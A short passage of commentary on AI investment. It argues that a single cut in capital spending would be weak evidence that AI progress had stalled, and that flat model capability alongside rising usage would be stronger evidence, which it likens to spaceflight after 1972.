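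A single cut in capital spending would be weak evidence that AI had stalled. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late, and cheaper chips or better methods could also let companies spend less without slowing down. The evidence would be much stronger if spending fell and the best models stopped improving while the number of people using AI kept rising. That would resemble spaceflight after 1972, when the number of satellites grew but nobody went to the Moon.
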